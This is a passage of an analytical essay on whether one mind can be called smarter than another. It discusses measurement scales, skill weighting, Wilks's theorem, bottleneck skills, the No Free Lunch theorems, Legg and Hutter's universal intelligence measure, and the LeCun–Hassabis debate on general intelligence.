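They prefer to question the condition about rescaling. If Fiona's reading score goes from 40 to 80, she may have learned to read twice as fast, or someone may have started counting half-pages. A sensible ranking should ignore the second change but not necessarily the first. In the theorem the two are indistinguishable, because a score is a number without a unit. If we keep the units, we can say that a line of verse is worth 1½ pages. Fiona's hour is then worth 70 pages and George's 72. If we count words of verse instead of lines, each word is worth 3/16 of a page, and the totals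 are still 70 and 72.

So different types of scale don't make a total impossible. But Hedden and Nebel don't propose a particular rate of exchange, so we can't use their argument to decide whether a line is worth one page or two.

Testers usually get a common unit by comparing each person with a reference group. Everyday speech does something similar when we say that Ella is heavier for a baby than Denis is for a three-year-old, an example Van Rooij discusses in *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*. This can be true even if Denis weighs more. The linguist Alan Bale explains such claims as comparisons of positions in two rankings, here Ella's among babies and Denis's among three-year-olds. Van Rooij objects that this can create information from nothing, because we may start with only two rankings, one by height and one by wisdom, and end up saying that one person is three times as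 tall as another is wise.

Measuring leads in standard deviations avoids that objection when the original scores have real intervals, but it makes the comparison depend on the group. If reading speeds have a standard deviation of 10 pages and verse scores one of 10 lines, Fiona's 10-page lead in reading is 1 standard deviation and George's 8-line lead in verse is 0.8. In a group where verse scores vary only half as much, his lead is 1.6. Fiona would be cleverer in the first group and George in the second, even though their own scores are the same in both.

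### Weights

Even with a common unit, we have to choose weights. In the earlier example, the composer's levels were 9 for music and 4 for novels, and his sister's were 3 and 8. With equal weights, his average is 6.5 and hers is 5.5. If music counts for 30 per cent and novels for 70, his average is 5.5 and hers is 6.5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single score for intelligence is arbitrary in this way. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights the types, measures a system's performance on each and combines the results in a formula. The formula might even include a penalty so that brilliance at one type of task couldn't make up for incompetence at the others. Suppose this formula, Model X, gives the system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about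 as plausible and gives a very different result.

The decathlon combines ten events into one score. Daley Thompson won it at the 1984 Olympics with 8,797 points, one short of Jürgen Hingsen's world record. New scoring tables came into force the following year, and under them Thompson's performance was worth 8,847 points and Hingsen's record 8,832. The order of the two performances depends on which table is used, and neither table is the true measure of all-round athletic ability.

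Both tables would still put either man far above an ordinary Army recruit. A different number from Model Y may also reflect only a different scale, just as 68 degrees Fahrenheit is the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius. Whether we can call one mind smarter than another depends on whether reasonable models rank the two in the same order, and for some pairs they do.

We can therefore apply D'Ambrosio and Hedden's test to weights by ranking one mind above another only when all reasonable weightings agree. The economist Amartya Sen studied such rankings, which Hedden and Nebel call intersection quasiorderings. The composer's weighted average is higher than his sister's whenever music counts for more than 40 per cent. If every weight between 30 and 70 per cent is reasonable, the reasonable weightings disagree, so neither sibling ranks above the other, as premise 3 requires.

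The same rule gives a more exact version of premise 4. Suppose no skill may count more than *K* times as much as any other. The weighting least favorable to the sister gives music *K* times the weight of each of the two thousand skills on which she leads. She still has the higher total if her brother's lead in music is less than 2,000/*K* times the size of each of her leads. With *K* = 100, he would need a lead 20 times as large as each of hers to draw level.

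If he is Beethoven, five standard deviations ahead of his sister in music, and she is a tenth of a standard deviation ahead in everything else, his lead is 50 times each of hers. She then wins under every weighting only if *K* is less than 40. Someone who thinks that composing might reasonably count for 50 times as much as parallel parking has a good reason to hesitate to rank her higher. If each of her leads were half a standard deviation, *K* would have to reach 200 to justify hesitating.

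Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one robust comparison, writing that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Narrowness isn't quite the opposite of intelligence, but they call an intelligence more general the broader the range of goals and environments in which it can succeed. Their case against a precise score is strong, but their case against ranking minds at all is much weaker. They would reply that people have chosen the metrics and the list of tasks, and that no unbiased list exists over all possible goals and environments, but that is a separate objection about what to count.

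A weight may also have more or less influence than it appears to. *Importance weights* are numbers that express how much each dimension matters to a decision-maker. According to *Specifying Importance Weights Consistent with a Covariance Structure* (1991), these give the wrong order unless the dimensions have equal variance and almost no correlation. Suppose a school adds marks for music and writing with equal weights, but music marks have a standard deviation of 20 and writing marks one of 5. If the two are unrelated, music accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in the totals. Correlation can also distort the result, because a school that added separate marks for overlapping kinds of writing would count writing talent more than once.

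The warning holds when a weight is meant to set a skill's share of influence over the ranking, but not when it is meant to set how much a mark in one skill is worth relative to a mark in another. If one more mark in music is worth the same as one more in writing, the school should add the raw marks, even if nearly all the differences between pupils' totals then come from music.

### When weights hardly matter

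Correlation between abilities complicates weighting them by importance, but it also makes the choice of weights matter less. The American statistician Samuel Wilks established this second effect in 1938, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) summarises his theorem as showing that, under common circumstances, almost all weighted composites of the same variables correlate highly with one another. People who rank job applicants by a composite will therefore get nearly the same order whichever weights they use.

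An extreme case shows why. Suppose Model X is the average of *n* skills and Model Y is the average of *n* different skills, so each gives zero weight to the other's skills. Every skill has a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of skills correlates at *r*.

Every skill in X has a covariance of *r* with every skill in Y, so the two averages also have a covariance of *r*. The variance of each average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because the parts specific to single skills shrink as *n* grows while the shared part doesn't. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the models:

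*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 skills in each model and *r* = 0.5, the correlation between X and Y is 500/500.5, or 0.999. By the bell-curve formula used earlier, X and Y would put 98.6 per cent of pairs of people in the same order, although they share no skills. If the skills are independent, the correlation is 0, and X and Y would put only half of the pairs in the same order.

| Skills in each model | Skills unrelated | Skills correlate at 0.3 | Skills correlate at 0.5 |
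|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

For human abilities, then, there is often no plausible Model Y that gives a very different order, provided both models are broad. Even with ten skills in each and a correlation of 0.5, X and Y would still order one pair in seven differently, so the title of the 1998 article is too strong as a general rule.

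Changing the weights on the same skills usually affects a total much less than replacing the skills. Suppose two people each give random weights between 0 and 1 to a thousand unrelated skills. The two sets of totals still correlate at about 0.75, because both include every skill. If the skills correlate with each other at 0.5, the totals correlate almost perfectly. Negative weights can remove the correlation, though hardly anyone would propose one for a skill in a measure of intelligence. If two skills are equally variable, the difference between their scores is uncorrelated with the sum, however closely the skills correlate.

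Two models can agree almost perfectly about who has the higher total, but both totals can still be poor guides to who is better at a particular skill, such as writing a symphony. Like the general factor, the average of a long list of skills leaves out about half of the variation between people in any one skill when the skills correlate at 0.5, and about 70 per cent when they correlate at 0.3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right that a single scale loses a great deal of information when the correlations are weak.

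High correlations are also little help in ranking two people chosen because their profiles are uneven. The composer and his sister could be among the 1.4 per cent of pairs that X and Y rank differently, and if the list contains only music and novels, there are too few abilities for an average to settle who ranks higher.

The most important limit is that the result holds only in a population where the skills correlate. In people, the grip strength of one hand is a good guide to that of the other, as Alexander's figures showed, but it would be a very poor guide in male fiddler crabs, which have one huge claw and one small one. Which of two crabs came out stronger, or whether a crab came out stronger than a person, would depend heavily on whether we measured the left claw or the right.

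A machine might exceed nearly everyone on all thousand skills in Model X and fall below nearly everyone on all thousand in Model Y, even though the two models would still correlate at 0.999 among people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the corresponding point about IQ tests, which at best correlate with wider abilities "in one species". To use Wilks's theorem to compare AI systems with one another, researchers would first need to find out whether skills correlate among those systems. Even then, the theorem wouldn't apply to comparisons between a machine and a person, which would need correlations across a population that included both.

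One rule is to call one mind smarter than another only if its total is higher under every reasonable weighting of skills. This rule doesn't depend on how skills correlate in other minds. It may settle fewer comparisons between very different minds, because when each is far ahead in some skills, the choice of weights can more easily change which total is higher.

### Bottlenecks

Adding abilities also means that enough of one can always make up for a lack of another, whatever positive weights we give them. Van Rooij treats cleverness, for the sake of argument, as two abilities, one with numbers and one with people. He judges that if Sue is only slightly worse than John with numbers and much better with people, she is cleverer. If John scores 5 with numbers and 6 with people, and Sue scores 4 and 10, then Sue comes out ahead, as Van Rooij judges, whether we add the scores (14 to 11) or multiply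 them (40 to 30). If we instead judge each person by their weaker ability, John comes out ahead, 5 to 4.

These rules belong to one family. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses it to vary how far an AI system's strengths can offset its weaknesses. For *k* scores, the generalised mean is

((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₖᵖ)/*k*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *k*th root of the product and so ranks minds in the same order as the product. When *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The table compares a specialist with levels of 10 and 2 and an all-rounder with levels of 5 and 5.

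| Rule | Specialist (10, 2) | All-rounder (5, 5) | What the scales must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 6.0 | 5.0 | A way to compare gains on the two skills |
| Geometric mean | 4.5 | 5.0 | A real zero for each skill |
| Harmonic mean | 3.3 | 5.0 | Real zeros and a common unit |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 5.0 | A way to compare levels on the two skills |

The specialist scores higher only when *p* is above about 0.35. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* suggests averaging the results over a range of *p* instead of choosing a single value, but someone still has to choose the range.

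The last column of the table shows how multiplying instead of adding can solve one measurement problem and create another. Multiplying pages by lines gives 800 for Fiona and 840 for George, and multiplying pages by words gives 6,400 and 6,720. George leads by 5 per cent both times, so changing the unit doesn't affect the comparison, as it does with a sum.

But a product does depend on the zero. Adding 10 to all four levels in the table, which an interval scale allows, gives the specialist 20 × 12 = 240 and the all-rounder 15 × 15 = 225, so their order reverses. Van Rooij offers a weighted product for scores that have no fixed zero, but this example shows that it won't work for them. The weights in his formula would also have to be exponents to affect the order, because as multipliers they change everyone's product by the same factor.

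Whether skills can make up for one another depends on the task. Pilots on international routes must be able to talk to air traffic controllers, usually in English. Examiners rate their language on six aspects, including pronunciation, vocabulary and comprehension, and the lowest rating becomes the pilot's overall level. Averaging the ratings would be dangerous because a high score for vocabulary could hide poor comprehension. A pilot who can't understand "hold short of the runway" over the radio may taxi into the path of another aircraft, however large their vocabulary.

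This pilot's comprehension is a *bottleneck*, a weak skill that limits the result however strong the other skills are. Many bottlenecks make success less likely without preventing it. Suppose a job has five steps, each succeeding or failing independently, and the job fails if any step fails. One worker gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. A second worker gets each of four steps right 99 per cent of the time and the fifth only half the time. Their averages are almost equal, at 90 and 89 per cent, but the first worker completes the job 59 per cent of the time and the second only 48 per cent.

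If the second worker became perfect at the four easy steps, the job would still succeed only half the time. Raising the weak step to 90 per cent would bring the rate to 86 per cent. A product of probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them, so modest progress on the weak skill can raise the success rate of such a job far more than further progress on a strong one, which may add almost nothing.

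Neither a product nor a minimum works as a score for intelligence as a whole, because everyone has a zero somewhere on a list of thousands of skills. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, to take two of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples. Either method would therefore give Einstein and a toddler the same score, zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* warns that a minimum may be impractical even on a shorter list, because it doesn't change until the weakest score improves.

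Whether a weak ability is a bottleneck therefore depends on the task. The pilot's poor comprehension doesn't stop him from writing a fine novel in his own language. Adding abilities together is roughly right for some purposes, as when a school needs someone to teach either music or writing for as many hours as possible. For flying, it is better to use the lowest ability as the score. Premise 5 avoids much of the difficulty because a practical task also determines how skills combine, but the answer will vary by task.

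A weak skill also limits a result only if nobody else can supply that skill. The composer scores 9 for music but 4 for writing, while his sister scores 3 for music and 8 for writing. Either one's weak skill would spoil an opera written alone, but together they can use his music and her words. Likewise, a serious weakness may hold a machine back when it works alone, but hardly at all when a person or another program can do that part of the work.

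## Which skills count and how to count them

Someone has to list the skills before anyone can tally, average or weight them. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the sister is better at "two thousand things", but Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain what counts as a single thing.

Composing can count as one skill or as three: harmony, counterpoint (fitting independent melodies together) and orchestration (sharing out the notes among the instruments). If the brother is better at all three, he leads his sister by three to one. She can then divide novel-writing into plot, dialogue, description and character, which puts her ahead by four to three. He can respond by dividing orchestration into writing for strings, woodwind, brass and percussion, which changes the score again even though neither sibling's abilities have changed.

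Subdividing skills can also reverse the earlier comparison between an ordinary adult and the chess program Stockfish. If chess is a single skill, the adult has thousands of skills and Stockfish has one. But if playing each chess position well is a separate skill, Stockfish has far more skills than the adult, because there are far more possible positions than tasks in anyone's life, and Stockfish would play nearly all of those positions better than the adult.

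Dividing a skill into smaller ones can reveal a real difference. A brother may be a better composer than his sister overall but worse at counterpoint, which only a finer list would show. But the dividing can go on forever, so a tally of two thousand skills to one means little until we know who made the list and how.

### Two thousand skills or four

A lopsided tally is weaker evidence when the skills overlap. Statisticians can estimate how much the overlap shrinks the list by calculating the *participation ratio*, the number of dimensions that a set of scores effectively has. They take the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which also gave the general factor's share of variance, and divide the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. For *k* unrelated skills, every eigenvalue is 1, so the ratio is *k*²/*k*, or *k*. If all the skills rise and fall together exactly, one eigenvalue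 is *k* and the rest are zero, so the ratio is 1.

When every pair of skills correlates at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* and each of the others is 1 − *r*. They add up to *k*, and their squares add up to *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*². The effective number of dimensions is therefore

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)

For 2,000 skills that correlate at 0.5, this is 2,000/500.75, or about 4.

| Skills on the list | Unrelated | Correlate at 0.3 | Correlate at 0.5 |
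|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 |

The ratio never exceeds 1/*r*², however long the list grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the last 1,900 skills add only about a tenth of a dimension.

This doesn't mean that people have four abilities. In the example, one dimension common to every skill accounts for half of the variance, and the other half is spread thinly over 1,999 more. The ratio can also overcorrect. If music and novel-writing are unrelated, they make two dimensions, but entering the music scores three times lowers the ratio to 1.6, even though the people haven't changed.

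When one person outperforms another at many tasks for the same reason, whether to count each task separately depends on what the count is for. If she does better at two thousand tasks because of her good memory, they provide little more evidence about the causes of her success than a handful would, but all two thousand belong in a record of what she can do. Literacy, for example, is a single advantage, but a person who can read does better than one who can't at following recipes, checking contracts, catching trains and many other tasks.

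### Ways to repair the count

One fix is to count only skills that vary independently, so that the composer can't gain by splitting orchestration into parts that always go together. But skills vary independently only within some population, and, as with Wilks's theorem, we can't rely on correlations among people when comparing a person with a machine. The fix also neglects skills that nearly all adults have, such as recognising a familiar face or walking across a cluttered room. These skills hardly contribute to the differences between people, but a machine that lacked them would be at a serious disadvantage.

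Another way to count skills is to add up the prices of the tasks that people pay for. Splitting a task into parts then doesn't raise the total. If a film studio pays $900 for a score, listing the harmony, counterpoint and orchestration separately doesn't make the score worth $2,700. But plenty of important work, such as raising one's own children, is unpaid. Prices also depend on scarcity. Observatories once paid people to do long calculations by hand, but almost nobody would pay for that now that computers do it nearly free. A machine that masters a task may thus lower its price, so a tally in current prices could show the machine's lead shrinking as its skill spreads. Using prices from a fixed date would avoid this.

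Weighting skills by their stakes comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares need. A skill's stakes are how much would change if someone did the task better or worse, so preventing epidemics would count for more than juggling, regardless of what either pays. But stakes are hard to estimate, someone has to decide which changes matter, and stakes don't simply add up when one weak skill limits others.

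In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) found the same difficulty in a proposal to define intelligence as doing well at a broad range of tasks. Its proponents admitted that they didn't yet know which tasks to use, or how to measure each one's breadth, importance and relevance. Legg and Hutter consider these some of the most central problems in designing an intelligence test.

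In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want to replace intelligence with generality, which they define as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. A robot that was excellent at handball and badminton but poor at polo could rank above or below an all-rounder, depending on how often polo came up. The definition works without a fixed list of tasks, but it still needs the tasks' probabilities, which act as weights.

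Dhar and colleagues recognise that a plain average shifts with the choice of tasks. They propose arranging tasks by difficulty and measuring how tightly a system's successes cluster at the easy end. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread of the successes. This measure can distinguish a system that fails only at hard tasks from one that fails unpredictably, but it doesn't rank systems by capability. By their formula, a system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty *H* and at nothing harder has a spread of √(*H*³/12). If it improved to handle tasks twice as difficult, its generality would fall to about a third of its previous value.

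### Why not count every possible task?

Comparing minds on every possible task would avoid the need to choose a list, but the comparison is useless if every task counts equally. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose three boxes stand in a row, and each either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Hannah and Ivan may each open two boxes, and both start with the left one. Hannah expects coins to lie next to each other, so she opens the middle box next if the left one holds a coin, and the right box if it doesn't. Ivan opens the right box if the left one holds a coin, and the middle box if it doesn't.

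| Where the coins are | Coins Hannah finds | Coins Ivan finds |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 |
| Middle and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Left and right | 1 | 2 |
| Left and middle | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

After the first box, four arrangements remain possible. Two have a coin in the middle and two have one on the right, so what Hannah has seen doesn't help her choose between the unopened boxes. Someone who picked the second box at random would also average one coin.

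The general theorem replaces boxes with any finite set of options and coins with any finite set of values. A problem *f* assigns a value to every option. For two search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that each try *m* different options,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem *f*, and *d* is any particular sequence of values that the search might turn up. In the example, each of the four possible sequences (coin then coin, coin then empty, and so on) turns up in exactly two of the eight arrangements for both players. So Hannah and Ivan tie on any measure of success that depends only on what they find. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes a similar theorem for learning from examples, which concerns predictions about cases outside the training data.

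If all these problems counted equally, no mind would be a better searcher than any other, or than blind chance. That is a good reason not to count them equally, because most of them have no pattern for anyone to discover. General ability could still exist in a world that does have patterns. For example, if the two arrangements in which coins and empty boxes alternate never occur, Hannah finds seven coins in the remaining six arrangements and Ivan finds five.

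Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie when the possible problems are equally likely. Shuffling the contents of the boxes in any possible arrangement must always produce an arrangement that is also possible. The three arrangements with exactly one coin meet this condition, and Hannah and Ivan tie on them with two coins each. Removing the alternating arrangements breaks the condition, because moving a lone coin from the right box to the middle produces one of the arrangements that was removed. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem that arise in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

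Wolpert agrees that the theorem is not an argument for treating all problems as equally likely, but he warns that merely knowing they aren't doesn't show which method is better. If the missing arrangements were instead "right" and "left and middle", Ivan would lead by seven to five. A method's success depends on how well it fits the problems that actually come up.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses these theorems as uninteresting because a mind only needs to do well in almost all environments. But when all problems are weighted equally, Hannah's losses exactly balance her gains, so they aren't rare exceptions. The better reply is that the world rarely presents the problems on which she loses.

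The same post argues that human intelligence isn't general over all computer programs, because a person would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen program does. A commenter objected that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs either. Both points seem right, so people aren't general in this sense, but neither is anything we might compare them with.

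### Weighting every task by its simplicity

Legg and Hutter kept every computable task in their measure but gave up equal weights. They had to, since there are infinitely many tasks and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, which can describe a game, a puzzle or a job. The formal version is

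Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

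The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think that anyone who considers 10 the intelligent answer already accepts the razor, and their weights reward agents that rely on it.

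This solves the problem of subdivision, because the list already contains every computable task and the weights add up to no more than 1. Naming ten thousand varieties of chess adds nothing to the sum. Deep Blue scores very low, since chess has a small weight and the machine is useless at everything else. It even ranks below a crude learner that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result for a measure of general intelligence.

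They are less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain deals with information from the senses, so they suggest that a person might not score particularly well compared with some machine-learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore set out to build a practical test that approximates it.

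Even an exact score would have little to do with the composer and his sister. A program describing an environment in which people listen to music and decide whether they like it would have to include something like a human audience. If that took only a thousand bits, music would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the best composer alive would add less to their score by composing than by getting very slightly better at guessing the tosses of a biased coin. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The objection seems fair if the aim is to compare minds by their effects on the world, because a task's simplicity is no guide to how often it comes up or how much depends on it.

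### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the reference machine used to define K, because a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, but 20 extra bits divide a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching could change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expected simple reference machines to rank highly intelligent agents in much the same order.

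Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that nothing in the definition guarantees this. They consider an environment in which one choice of first action brings the agent full reward for ever and the other brings none. For a suitably odd reference machine, this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Any agent that happens to make the right first choice then scores above 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do.

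They show by similar constructions that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on a given reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

Dominance works no better than the weighted score. Leike and Hutter prove that when all computable environments count, no agent dominates any other. If two agents behave differently at some point, one environment can lead both to that point and afterwards reward only the first agent's choice, while another can do the same for the second agent's choice. Each agent therefore does better than the other in one of these environments. For example, a toddler would beat Einstein on a computable task that rewards only what the toddler would do.

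Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would design one except to prove a theorem. We could therefore call one agent more intelligent only when it ranks higher under every reasonable reference machine, as we did earlier with reasonable weightings. Someone would still have to decide which machines are reasonable. One suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but Leike and Hutter reply that this moves the choice to the standard machine. Counting everything therefore still requires a human judgement about computer languages, which is harder to defend than one about which skills matter more.

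### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that evolution specialised people, though they think of themselves as general. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans are terrible at because they don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves.

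Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he called brains "extremely general", because in principle their architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

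Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

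Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here. "Enough time" may be longer than the age of the universe. By Hassabis's standard, a quick learner and a hopelessly slow one could be equally general, so the standard can't show that either is smarter. But a tiny fraction of all possible problems may include nearly every problem that anyone cares about, and Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is evidence that the range of problems humans can solve is remarkably wide in practice.

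Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against the goal of building artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They restate it in terms of energy, arguing that if a system divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This differs from Wolpert and Macready's argument, since their theorem doesn't involve energy. It also works only if every task needs its own share. The more skills overlap, the less a system has to divide its effort. Arithmetic, for example, helps with bookkeeping, navigation and physics without having to be learned separately for each.

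They sort definitions of AGI partly by whether a system must be able to do anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They reject "anything" as impossible and "anything humans can do" as too narrow to be truly general. In place of AGI they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps in human ability.

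The proposal judges a system by how fast it learns rather than by what it can already do. Goldfeder and colleagues think this makes progress easier to measure. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. But learning speed also has to be measured on particular tasks. Two systems may each learn faster on different ones, and ranking them would require deciding which tasks are "important", much as OpenAI's definition requires deciding which work is "economically valuable".

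LeCun's denial that intelligence is general therefore does little to weaken premise 4. In his own example, he compares two players and concludes that machines are better at chess than people. Someone who thinks that every mind is specialised can still hold that one mind is better than another at a wider range of important things. LeCun rejects warnings about superintelligence, but he and his co-authors have arrived at much the same standard as Yudkowsky and Soares, who refer to "skills of immense practical importance".

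### Practical importance

This standard avoids the problems of counting all possible tasks. Predicting random programs counts for little because few people's lives depend on it, and a toddler gets no credit for doing what the toddler was going to do anyway because nobody pays for that. Dividing a skill into ten parts also doesn't make it more important.

But the person who is better at more skills may not be better at the more important ones. Suppose the sister is better at two thousand party games and her brother is the better surgeon. She is clearly ahead by the count in premise 4, but a hospital following premise 5 would choose him. The example in the supplement seems compelling because we imagine that the two thousand skills and the one skill are all of ordinary importance. If we weigh skills by what depends on them, being better at two thousand of them doesn't by itself put someone ahead.

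In that case, a machine might be extremely powerful without being broad. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a dangerous intelligence needs to be smart in only one dangerous domain, such as designing viruses. The reply was that a general system can search through many approaches, while a narrow one has a single approach that has to work. Breadth is therefore valuable in practice too, especially when circumstances change or opponents adapt. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

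How much a skill matters also depends on who needs it and where. On a desert island, catching fish matters more than music or novels. Some psychologists include this in their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote Anne Anastasi, who defines it as the combination of abilities that people need to survive and advance in a particular culture, and Robert Sternberg, who defines it as skill in achieving whatever one wants within one's own social and cultural setting. On either definition, the less intelligent of two people could become the more intelligent if both moved to another country.

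A comparison can depend on the setting or purpose and still be a matter of fact. A camel copes better than a polar bear in the Sahara, and worse on sea ice. Neither animal is better adapted overall, but the question has an answer once a place is specified. Similarly, it can be true or false that one mind is better than another at the skills that matter for running a hospital, even if the question of which is smarter has no definite answer.

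People with different purposes could reasonably weigh the skills differently, which weakens the claim that a machine is smarter than a person in every sense. It hardly weakens the forecast about AI's effects, because that forecast already refers to a particular environment, the actual world. People who disagree about music and fiction still mostly agree that food, medicine, money and military power matter. A system that outdid everyone at the skills for gaining control of those things would affect even people who cared about none of them. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that machines will acquire those skills and succeed with them despite whatever people and other machines do in response.

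The standard has a practical weakness, because a skill's importance changes as the world changes. Climbing stairs and opening doors matter to a robot in a building designed for people, but much less in a warehouse designed for robots. As businesses reorganise their work around machines, a machine may overtake people on this standard without improving.

People can also change their view of which skills matter to suit the result. LeCun observes that physics and calculus seemed uniquely intellectual, yet computers mastered them decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can. A critic of AI could respond to such a success by deciding that the skill never needed much intelligence, and an enthusiast could leave out whatever machines do badly. To prevent both, someone has to settle on the list of tasks before seeing the scores, and existing job descriptions are an obvious place to start.

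## Comparing humans with other animals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one mind can far surpass another even if there is no single scale of intelligence. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, "and yet humans are able to blow chimpanzees out of the water". Human intelligence has many limitations, but it put people on the moon. They think a similar gap could open between AI and people.

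Some researchers test many animals of one species to see whether those that do well at one task also do well at others. Others ask the same question about whole species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, write *g* for a general factor within one species and *G* for a general factor across species.

Neither factor implies the other. Among cars, speed and luggage space may be unrelated or even opposed, since sports cars are fast but have small boots. In a mixed collection of cars and bicycles, the two are strongly correlated, because nearly every car beats every bicycle on both. Similarly, humans could beat chimpanzees at almost everything even if abilities were unrelated among people and among chimpanzees.

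### Differences within a species

Most of the evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. In a common battery of five tasks, a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find its way through a maze, tell odours apart and navigate a pool of water. In one study that Burkart and colleagues review, 56 mice took this battery, and the general factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. If the tasks were unrelated, the figure would be 20 per cent in a very large group and roughly 28 per cent in a group of 56, where chance correlations inflate it. If every pair of tasks correlates equally, 38 per cent implies a correlation of about 0.2. Most of the other mouse studies report between 30 and 40 per cent, though one with 60 mice found no general factor.

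Mice that explore more tend to do better across the battery, so the tests might partly measure boldness. But in a study of 69 mice, those that had spent time in a dozen unfamiliar places before testing explored more than the others without doing any better on the tasks.

Training experiments on mice could also help to explain *g* in people. In a study of 29 mice, working memory training raised performance across the test battery, largely because it improved selective attention. The benefit was smaller when the training demanded less attention. Process overlap theory predicts this, but someone who thinks *g* has a single common cause could reply that attention is a large part of that cause.

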